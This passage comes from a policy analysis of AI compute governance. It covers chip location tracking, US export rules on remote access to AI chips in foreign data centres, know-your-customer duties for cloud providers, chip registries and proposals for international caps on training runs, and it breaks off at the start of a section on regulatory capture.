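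The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The association could still be right that nobody has tested tracking on millions of chips whose owners may want to defeat it, but that is more a reason to run trials than to reject the idea.

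On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. The requirement covers *neoclouds*, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. This is a major change, since the software had been optional, but the requirement is still Nvidia's own policy. It also depends on knowing who has the chips, so it may miss the buyers who matter most.

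The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December, but its chances had improved. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for decades. The current version would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because monitoring that relies on customers' own records could miss the same false paperwork as before.

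China objects to location checks on security grounds. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20 chip, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or any way to shut them down remotely. A government can reasonably worry if a foreign company can locate the chips in its data centres, even if the feature does nothing else. The objection matters most for chips that China can buy legally, since Chinese companies may choose Huawei's instead. It is a weaker objection to tracking chips that were never supposed to be in China.

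## Cloud companies and data centres as compute providers

Location checks don't identify who is using a chip, and probably only the data centre's operator knows. Compute providers are the companies in the supply chain that people most often compare with banks. Like a bank, a provider opens accounts for customers, serves them for months or years, and can end the service.

### The 2023 proposal

Egan and Heim based a whole policy on the comparison. When they wrote, US law did not oblige cloud companies to verify who their customers were before renting them advanced AI chips. They proposed a know-your-customer scheme with four parts:

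1. The government sets a threshold of computing use, and smaller customers are unaffected.
2. The provider identifies each customer above the threshold.
3. The provider keeps records, looks for signs of fraud and reports any customer that matches one of the government's "high-risk" profiles.
4. The provider refuses customers that the government considers dangerous, such as companies on the Entity List.

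The threshold would be a total number of calculations, or operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate this total without looking at the customer's code or data:

$$C = n \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the most operations each can do per second, $u$ is the fraction of that maximum the customer achieves, and $t$ is the time in seconds. An H100 can do about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 10,000 of them run at 40 percent of their maximum for 90 days, they do about $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. A provider that doesn't know $u$ can set it to 1 and get an upper limit. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly, partly because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models.

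A compute provider's reporting duty would be narrower than a bank's. The provider would check customers against a profile from the government instead of reporting whatever it found suspicious. That should produce fewer useless reports, but the provider would have less reason to report something odd that the profile missed.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, because it could take business away from American cloud companies and push China towards its own technology. They preferred to let most of these customers rent under supervision, arguing that a provider can restrict or shut off digital access at any stage, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

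A provider can stop a training run within minutes, faster than any other company in the supply chain could. But developers save copies of a model as they train it. If a provider cuts off a customer on day 80 of a 100-day run, the customer may already have downloaded the latest copy and can finish training elsewhere. Cutting off access is therefore most useful early in a run, when the provider has had the least time to notice anything wrong.

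### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for compute providers. As *securers*, they protect AI models and data centres from theft and attack. This protection matters because a thief who copies a trained model does not need the chips that trained it. As *record keepers*, they log how much computing power each customer uses. As *verifiers*, they check customers' identities and some of their activities. As *enforcers*, they restrict or refuse service.

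According to the paper, providers can tell from billing records and basic technical data how much computing a customer has used, and probably whether the customer is training a large model or running an existing one. These records don't show what data went into the model or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. To check those things, a provider would currently need direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, and they acknowledge that customers may try to disguise one kind of work as another.

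They expect the scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover only providers able to support large-scale AI and customers running jobs that cost at least tens of millions of dollars. How many providers it would cover depends on where the government sets the threshold. Few companies can rent out tens of thousands of advanced chips in one place, but many more can rent out several hundred.

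### Customer identification and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along similar lines. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including beneficial owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, had called for these reports, provisionally for models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

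President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The department could have continued with the identification duty, which had a separate legal basis in an order Trump signed in 2021, but no final rule seems to have followed. Heim and colleagues had wanted to cover American customers too, since an American company could also develop a dangerous model.

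The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mainly limited where chips could go. It sorted countries into tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, limits on the computing power that most other countries could import, and a near-total ban for countries under arms embargoes. In most countries, a customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which is about 1,700 H100s. Approved companies could build larger data centres abroad. The rule also controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These controls would have limited the training that foreign data centres could do for Chinese companies.

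When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it had no replacement ready. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this left companies based in China unable to buy the most advanced AI chips legally but apparently able to rent them in other countries, and data centres grew up in South-East Asia to serve them. BIS formally removed the tiers, the controls on model weights and the special approvals for data centres in November 2026. National Law Review notes that BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so chips made abroad are still covered.

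### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its data-centre control applies when a supplier knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The supplier then needs a licence to send AI chips or servers to that data centre, and BIS decides on applications case by case.

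National Law Review converts the limit into numbers of chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At $35,000 per chip, the price in the Lui case, 758 H100s would cost about $27 million. They would fill 95 servers and draw about 1 megawatt. That is a tenth of the power at which BIS told sellers in 2025 to look closely at a data centre. By contrast, the 17,544 processors that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 would exceed the limit about 79 times over.

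The limit is low by the standards of the leading AI companies. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to do the $10^{26}$ operations in Biden's order. But they could train a strong model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which does these calculations about as fast as an H100. Counting chip-hours alone, 758 H100s could do the same training in about five months.

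BIS limits how many chips a customer can use at once, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to limit the total amount of computing. The number of chips is easier to check in advance, since the seller and the data centre can usually find it in the contract. But the rule apparently sets no minimum period, so renting 1,000 H100s for an afternoon would exceed the limit while renting 700 for five years would not, even though the second customer could do thousands of times more computing. A fixed TPP limit also permits fewer chips with each new generation, so BIS will have to raise it to keep ordinary business customers below it.

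The export control doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering it, although other laws, such as sanctions, might apply. US authorities can inspect or close an American data centre more easily than a foreign one, which may be a reason to treat it differently. But officials may not know which data centre to inspect without the 2024 proposal, which was meant to identify American cloud companies' foreign customers.

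### Which computing power counts

BIS adds up the computing power in *linked data centres*, so a company can't avoid the limit simply by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough for them to count as linked. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, neither site exceeds the limit by itself. If the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million TPP and the control applies.

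The limit also seems to apply to all customers from the restricted countries together. If so, a data centre that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would exceed it. Operators may not think of those companies as one group, so they need a running total across all such customers as well as a file on each.

The customer's place of registration makes no difference if its ultimate parent is in a restricted country, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company counts as Chinese. This test differs from the banks' 25 percent test for beneficial owners. A Singapore company with a 30 percent Chinese shareholder would exceed the banks' threshold but might have no Chinese parent. The data centre would still have to ask about the shareholder to find out whether the company had one.

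The rule also covers indirect access. According to Katten, it applies if a customer outside the restricted countries trains or helps train models for a company inside one, or provides models to it. For example, a Thai software company might rent 1,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese bank. The work could need a licence even though the customer and its parent company are both Thai. The data centre would have to know about its customer's clients, and many banks know less than that about their own customers.

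The rule exempts *commercial recommender systems*, which choose the products or posts that a shopping site or social network shows its users. The chips must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten points out that BIS, in its explanation of the rule, says operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days, which contradicts the exemption. The exemption may also be hard to police, because a provider can usually measure how many chips a customer is using but may not be able to tell whether the customer is training a recommender system or a chatbot.

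### Records, and data centres that will not answer

BIS now expects a chip supplier to obtain information about the checks that a foreign data centre has made on the companies renting from it, and to be able to produce that information later. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as quoted in National Law Review.

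If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS will treat this warning sign as knowledge of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves it before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in US export law already includes awareness of a high probability. The new presumption stops suppliers from getting around that standard by asking few questions and accepting vague answers.

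The presumption should work well when information is withheld, but it is less effective when the information provided is false. A supplier that receives a complete and convincing set of false records, as the compliance team in the Super Micro case allegedly did, has no warning sign to resolve. An honest data centre can also lack the necessary information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

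The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries, its owner or operator needs permission, even if somebody else imported the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient this in writing. WilmerHale notes that data centres with American owners are not exempt.

Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is apparently not enough. Those without a licence after that date must stop or "face future export restrictions".

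### The dispute over remote access

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that a cloud company is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it.

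BIS can reply that the rule regulates chips, not a service. Governments have long made exports conditional on what the buyer will do with the goods, and the US export-control statute defines an *in-country transfer* as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. BIS now says that a data centre makes such a transfer when it begins a forbidden use, even if the chips do not move. An agency may also support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has.

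This argument is strongest for new shipments and weakest for existing arrangements. If a Malaysian data centre has rented the same chips to the same Chinese company since 2024, nobody is shipping anything and the use has not changed. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the data centre would break by continuing without a licence. Whatever the answer, BIS can certainly refuse to license new chips, so a data centre that expects to replace its equipment in a few years has a good reason to comply even if it thinks it would win in court.

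BIS also says some of this renting was already illegal. Since October 2023, its rules have required a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" based in China, wherever the chips go. BIS now interprets this to include supplying a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says companies that broke the old one should report themselves.

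The two tests can give opposite results. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 2,000 to a Chinese company, the older control doesn't apply because the customer uses only 20 percent of the total, but 2,000 H100s are well over the new limit. A data centre that rents all of its 600 H100s to a Chinese company is below the new limit, but BIS would apparently say the data centre has needed a licence since 2023.

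Several law firms disagree with this history. Jones Day says the new rule addresses a gap that had allowed remote access, and Legal 500 says export controls did not bar it before. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". These firms advise companies that could face penalties, so they have some interest in a narrow reading of the rules. But BIS's own published advice supports them, and a court would probably hesitate to punish a company for following that advice.

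The answer matters for Megaspeed, whose rentals to Alibaba had seemed legal as long as the chips stayed outside China. Under BIS's reading, the rentals might have needed a licence if Alibaba used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Other operators now have to decide whether to report something they believed was lawful. Reporting usually reduces a penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence of conduct that a court might not consider a violation.

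### How a data centre differs from a bank

A customer can spread its work across several providers, much as bank customers split deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. To get 7,000 H100s, a Chinese company could rent 700 from each of ten unrelated data centres, none of which would exceed 12 million TPP. If the company then connected the data centres itself, BIS might consider them linked, but none of the operators would probably know about the others.

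Splitting is less practical in computing than in banking. A thousand small deposits are worth as much as one large one, but chips that train a model together must exchange results constantly, and long distances between data centres slow this down. Running a finished model is easier to split, because each user's request can go to a different data centre. A limit on each data centre therefore hinders large training runs more than it restricts the use of AI. BIS can also respond to splitting by notifying a company individually that certain sales need a licence.

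The number of providers also matters, because a customer refused by one can apply to another. Cloud computing is already less concentrated than the hardware steps before it, and specialist clouds add more providers. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are also among the world's largest cloud companies. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight, and they consider international adoption essential. BIS has tried to do without international adoption by attaching the duty to the chip, because most foreign providers need to buy chips from an American designer.

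The rule resembles correspondent banking more than ordinary account opening in that a chip supplier must now question a foreign data centre about its customers, as a New York bank questions a foreign bank. The supplier may also have to refuse the data centre's next order. But the data centre can keep running the chips it already has, so the threat of refusal is strongest against providers that are still growing.

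Data centres may also react as correspondent banks did and drop customers who are probably harmless. Suppose a Malaysian operator earns $1 million a year in profit from a Chinese retailer that rents 100 H100s, and $50 million from its other customers. If keeping the retailer creates more than a 2 percent chance that suppliers will refuse to sell the operator chips, and a refusal would cost it a year's profit from the other customers, the operator is better off ending the contract. This is true even though the retailer uses less than a seventh of the limit.

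### Providers that develop AI or own part of a developer

An AI developer and its compute provider are often the same company or close partners, whereas bank rules are written on the assumption that the bank and its customer are different companies. Google and Meta train their leading models in their own data centres. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and rents computing power to it, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them.

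This causes little trouble for the November 2026 rule, which is about customers from restricted countries. But it is a serious obstacle to using compute providers to enforce safety rules on American developers, a use Egan and Heim hoped their scheme would eventually support. When Google trains a model for itself, it has no customer to identify, and officials already know who Google is. They would need an accurate account of how much computing the model took and what it can do, and only Google is in a position to check that.

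Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies might keep the same records for their own use of AI chips as for a customer's, but left the details to further research. Heim and colleagues said an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by describing its computing as internal. Recording internal use would put the information on file, but the company would still be keeping records on itself.

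A shareholding creates a weaker version of the same conflict. Suppose a cloud company owns 10 percent of a developer worth $500 billion and rents it $12 billion of computing power a year. Suspending the developer for a month would cost the cloud company $1 billion in rent, which is already a strong reason not to act. If the suspension also reduced the developer's value by 5 percent, the cloud company would lose another $2.5 billion on its shares, a loss that an independent provider would not face.

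A cloud company that develops its own models may be too strict with other developers, because they are its competitors. Through verification, it could learn when a rival is training a new model and how large the run is, and it could refuse service to delay that run on the pretext of safety. The narrow scope that Heim and colleagues expect to protect competition doesn't help much here, because the few customers large enough to fall within it are the ones most likely to be the provider's rivals.

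Officials can check some of this without relying on the provider. Records from chip suppliers and foundries show roughly how many AI chips a company has, which puts an upper limit on how much computing it could have done. A company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed could do about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ operations in a year, so it could not credibly deny having the capacity for a run of $10^{26}$ operations. But a large cloud company uses most of its chips to serve customers, and the total would not show whether such a run had taken place.

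## Which layers should carry which obligations

A chip supplier knows how many chips a data centre has bought, but usually only the data centre knows who is using them. All seven cases have similar gaps. In the table below, the fifth column shows how quickly a firm could undo a mistaken refusal, and the sixth shows how long a refusal takes to reduce the forbidden activity.

| Gatekeeper | Number of firms | What it can see | What it can refuse | Undoing a refusal | Time to take effect | Whose law binds it | How easily a customer can replace it |
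|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | About 8,500 in the US | The customer and its payments at that bank | Accounts, payments | Quick | Immediate | National law, based on FATF standards | Easily |
| Dollar clearing and Swift | 42 in CHIPS; one messaging network | Payment messages | Dollar payments, messages | Quick | Days | US law for clearing; EU law for Swift, under US pressure | Hard for dollars, easier for messages |
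| ASML | 1 for EUV, 3 for DUV | The factory | Machines, parts, servicing | Slow | A year or more for servicing, longer for machines | Dutch and EU law, under US pressure | No substitute for EUV |
| TSMC | 1 dominant foundry | The designer and the die | Making the chip | Months | Months | Taiwan's law; US law on foreign-made chips | SMIC, with older machines |
| Nvidia | 1 with 86% of the market | The chip's power and the direct buyer | Chips | Quick, unless the buyer has switched | Weeks to months | US law | Huawei, in limited numbers |
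| Server makers and resellers | Dozens of makers, up to thousands of resellers | The next buyer | Servers | Quick | At the next delivery | Local law; US law, which follows the goods | Easily |
| Compute providers | 3 with 63% of cloud revenue; hundreds or more in all | The customer, its chip use, probably the type of work | Access to chips | Minutes | Minutes | Local law; US law through the chip supply | Easily for small jobs |

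The firms that are hardest to replace know the least about how anyone uses the chips. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses a general form of this problem, the "accountability horizon", in which companies in the chain know little about anyone beyond the parties they have contracts with.

For hardware suppliers, a mistaken approval is also much harder to undo than a mistaken refusal. A bank can close an account and a compute provider can end a rental, but TSMC could not take back the dies that reached Huawei. A hardware supplier therefore has to finish its checks before it ships, while a compute provider can keep checking a customer it already serves.

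### Alternatives and successive checks

A customer can open an account if any one bank accepts them, but an AI chip has to pass through every stage of production and sale, because each stage depends on the one before.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose each gatekeeper has a 1 percent chance of being lax, and their failings are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ gatekeepers is lax is

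$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^n$$

That is about 3 percent for 3 gatekeepers and 95 percent for 300. Now suppose a chip has to pass three checks in a row, and each check misses 10 percent of violations. The chance that all three miss the same violation is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.1 percent, so together they would do better than a single check that misses 1 percent.

But this works only if every gatekeeper can recognise the violation. In the Sophgo case, only TSMC was well placed to do so, since ASML doesn't see chip designs and Nvidia had no part in the sale. In the Super Micro case, TSMC had properly made chips for an approved designer, so the server maker's check and Nvidia's mattered most. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre operator may be the only firm that knows. Often only one of three checks can catch a given kind of violation, and then 10 percent of violations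 get through instead of 0.1 percent.

The checks' failures must also be independent. Suppose each check still misses 10 percent of violations, but half of those misses come from a forged document that deceives all three firms. About 5 percent of violations would then get through, fifty times as many as if the failures were independent. Political pressure could have the same effect if it made several firms or agencies lenient at the same time.

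A layer with many competing firms also adds little. If a buyer can try 30 resellers, and each independently misses 10 percent of violations, at least one will accept the order about 96 percent of the time. If a chip designer's check also misses 10 percent of violations, adding the resellers' checks would reduce the share that get through from 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

### Tracking chips from the factory

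Sastry and colleagues describe several features that make compute attractive to regulate, but the features belong to different layers. Outsiders can detect a large data centre, a seller can refuse to supply a buyer, and only the production stages are highly concentrated. Their argument is a good reason to regulate compute, though it doesn't settle which firms should carry the obligations. They discuss both a chip registry and reporting by cloud companies, and acknowledge that they disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable.

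In a registry, each AI chip would get a unique identifier at the factory. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a shared ledger, and auditors could compare the ledger with the chips they found. How to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question. A factory could in theory make unregistered chips, though Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely. Inspectors could look for undeclared purchases of materials.

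*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities made chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Nearly all new chips come from a few known places, whereas a secret data centre may be hard to find, and several small ones might work together as one large one.

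A registry should have exposed the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's purchases, because Nvidia's partners would have had to report their sales. It would have helped less in the Super Micro case, because it would have listed the servers at the buyer's site, and the buyer allegedly had replicas to show inspectors. It might have missed the Sophgo dies completely, because nobody had classified them as AI chips. A registry therefore has to start with the foundry's test of which dies count, and it needs some way to confirm where the finished chips are.

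A registry with location checks would suit export limits best, because those limits depend largely on where chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten ways to check compliance and rates on-site inspections and location signals as highly effective, customer checks as moderately effective, and export document checks as weak. These ratings are judgments rather than test results, but they fit cases in which smugglers allegedly relied on false paperwork.

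Avellar and Grunewald also rate *random return requests* highly. These require a buyer to send back particular chips at short notice. If a buyer has secretly shipped 80 of its 800 chips to China, a request for 20 chips chosen at random has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one that the buyer no longer has. Forged documents would not help that buyer, though an honest buyer would lose the use of the requested chips for a while.

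The large distributors are better suited to carrying out checks on buyers than the resellers they supply. Avellar and Grunewald name only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and describe a much larger and more scattered group of resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are now liable for a reseller's diversion only if they knew or had reason to know of it. A duty to report every transfer would produce useful records even when nobody suspected diversion.

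### Watching use at the data centre

Chip tracking provides little information about how a chip is used, so a rule on reporting large training runs has to rely on compute providers and AI developers. Heim and colleagues compare the provider's role to that of an airline, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

The provider needs a reporting threshold. Egan and Heim accept that their threshold would miss some dangerous models, because covering every model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. A high threshold keeps the burden small. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough computing power for $10^{26}$ operations would cost at least $100 million. Their stated assumptions, an H100 running at 30 percent of its maximum speed for $5.60 an hour, imply about $520 million. At either price, few customers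 would have to report.

Officials would also need a way to check the reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity a provider has supplied to each customer, and they rate this approach as moderately effective. An outside audit would be most useful at companies such as Google, which train models in their own data centres and would otherwise be reporting on themselves. But the United States doesn't yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

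*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) would go further and limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. This would keep the chips in a smaller number of large data centres, which are easier to monitor. But small buyers would depend on companies that might compete with them, and a hospital with confidential records might have good reasons to own its hardware. The restriction would help enforcement, but the benefit seems too small to justify it if a registry could track the same chips.

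### An international cap on training

An export limit can still be useful if some chips escape it, because it makes forbidden computing scarcer and more expensive. An international cap on the size of training runs is more demanding, since one hidden run could defeat its purpose. Countries would have to track new chips, find existing ones and monitor how known chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the cap falls, finding existing chips is likely to be the first of these tasks to become impossible.

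The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The chips' locations are harder to trace than their owners. Epoch AI had identified facilities holding only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

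Satellites can find most data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. Smaller data centres are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and 100 H100s would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

Whether this matters depends on the cap. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap runs at levels from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, the 100 H100s in a container would reach $10^{24}$ operations in just under ten months. Even 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach $10^{27}$. An agreement with the highest cap could therefore still work if many small sites went undiscovered, but one with the lowest cap could not.

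For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart propose *compute accounting*. The operator declares what its chips have been doing, and inspectors verify enough of the declared work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of their maximum speed do about $10^{25}$ operations a month. If inspectors verify 90 percent of that work, the operator could hide at most about $10^{24}$ operations a month and would need ten months to exceed a cap of $10^{25}$. Inspectors could verify some of the work by rerunning it, but this requires a data centre that both countries trust with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examine need years of development.

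### The cost to lawful users

Successive checks also give honest buyers more chances to be refused. If each of three gatekeepers independently turned away 5 percent of honest buyers, about 14 percent would fail at least one check. An honest chip designer that TSMC rejects may also have no comparable manufacturer to turn to. Hardware suppliers therefore need clear standards and a quick appeals process, probably more than banks do.

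The records are valuable to competitors and foreign spies. A registry would show how much computing power each AI company owned, and reports on training runs could show how much a rival had spent on its latest model. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving out consumer hardware and small-scale computing, collecting as little private information as possible, and reviewing the rules periodically. Excluding small users also helps enforcement because officials have fewer records to examine.

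But an exclusion that protects small users can also help smugglers. The 27 servers in one of Lui's alleged orders held only 216 chips, far too few for the largest training runs. A registry meant to prevent diversion would need to record orders of that size, even if nobody had to investigate them. The threshold for reporting training runs could be much higher.

### How long the chokepoints will last

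Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes $10^{26}$ operations to train. After three years it would take about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ at the low estimate and $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ at the high one. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its maximum speed could do the smaller number of operations in two weeks. The high estimate may not hold for three years, but the range is far too wide for governments to assume that a fixed threshold will last.

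Sastry and colleagues reply that the leading companies benefit from the same improvements and have the most chips, so the most capable models should still need the most computing power. That supports using compute to watch the leading companies. It helps little against an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, because others will eventually reach that level with fewer chips. Some specialised models already need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train.

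Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Controls on large clusters will therefore do little to stop others from using a dangerous model once someone steals or publishes it.

Training across several sites is also becoming more practical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training across several data centres from training on hardware that volunteers contribute. Both make a run harder to detect and shut down, and help a developer stay below a threshold by splitting the work. Export controls still matter because the developer has to obtain the chips, and location tracking would still work. But a limit on each data centre, such as the 12 million TPP in the US rule, would be much less useful.

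Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow external one. The external connection could deliver a chatbot's answers but would be too slow for the data that chips exchange during training. This would let a data centre keep serving customers under a cap, although inspectors would have to make sure that nobody altered the connections.

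Chips already sold are a lasting weakness in any tracking system. Today's stock will make up only a quarter of the total after three years if factories add as much computing power each year as the world has now and nobody retires old chips. But the stock's computing power will not have changed, and Barnett points out that a large enough hidden stock could support a forbidden run however small its share of the total. He also expects some countries to stockpile chips before a cap takes effect, as Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the 2024 controls.

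Countries outside the regime can change their minds. Barnett rates a country's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, but progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. He points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because AI chips have far more civilian uses than missiles. The United States can influence many countries outside an agreement through the chips they need to buy, but has less influence over China, which can make some of its own.

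Governments may also weaken the chokepoints deliberately. Akimitsu wants industrial policy to reduce dependence on concentrated suppliers, and argues that China's hold on several minerals comes from the refineries it built, not from geology. Barnett wants to keep chip production concentrated so that governments can monitor it. A country that pays for new chip factories gains a more secure supply, but governments enforcing an international agreement would then have more factories to monitor. The conflict need not be serious if the new factories are in countries that accept monitoring.

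None of these changes is likely to remove the hardware chokepoints soon. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips will probably remain impractical for the next few years. The thresholds used to decide which users to watch are likely to become outdated much sooner than the controls on chip production.

### A provisional division of duties

The division of obligations below is an inference from the seven cases and the published proposals, and none of the works cited proposes it as a whole. Firms would do most of the checking at layers where they can recognise a violation, and would file simple reports at layers with too many firms to supervise closely.

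| Layer | Refuse | Report | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Factories the government names | Machines sold, moved and serviced | That each machine is where its owner says |
| Foundry and packaging | Designers without clearance | Every advanced die and chip made | The designer and the size of the die |
| Chip design | Buyers without clearance | The first buyer of every chip | Where chips are |
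| Server makers and distributors | Buyers who fail the checks | Every sale | The final user, site and power supply |
| Resellers | Names on a public list | Every sale | The buyer's identity |
| Compute providers | Customers the government names | Large training runs | Large customers and their owners |

The checks use different kinds of evidence so that one false document is less likely to defeat them all. A foundry can measure a die, a chip can respond to a location check, and a compute provider has billing records. Banks could add evidence from payments, such as the transfers from China in the Hao Global case.

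ASML's duties are mostly to refuse and report because it can't see whose chips a factory makes. Resellers have light duties because thorough checks cost them a larger share of their profit, and a dishonest reseller would not do them properly anyway. Distributors would check the resellers they supply.

Officials should decide the doubtful cases wherever possible, because Nvidia and other sellers lose money when they refuse an order. The US list of approved chip designers already works roughly this way. Officials could still make bad decisions, but they could compare records from several layers, which no single company can do.

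Putting this much responsibility on the government is also the plan's main practical weakness. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the 2027 fiscal year would fully solve these problems. If BIS could not compare the reports from different layers, the government might repeat its experience of the 1980s, when banks filed cash reports faster than it could process them.

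A registry of new chips should probably come before the more ambitious measures. It would help enforce existing export rules even if countries never agreed on a cap. It would also be hard to create after the fact, because every untracked chip that leaves a factory is one more that inspectors would later have to find.

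## Whether concentration makes capture more likely

Letting officials decide doubtful export orders helps only if the companies that want the sales cannot steer those officials. *Capture* means that a regulated industry, by its own effort, turns a rule or its enforcement away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. Economists have argued since the 1960s that small groups of large companies are especially good at getting what they want from governments, and several layers of the compute supply chain consist of such groups.

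### What a rule costs each firm

In *collective action*, Olson (2008) sets out an argument he first published in 1965. When a group persuades a government to drop a rule, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. Members of a large group therefore prefer to let others do the work, and often nobody does it.

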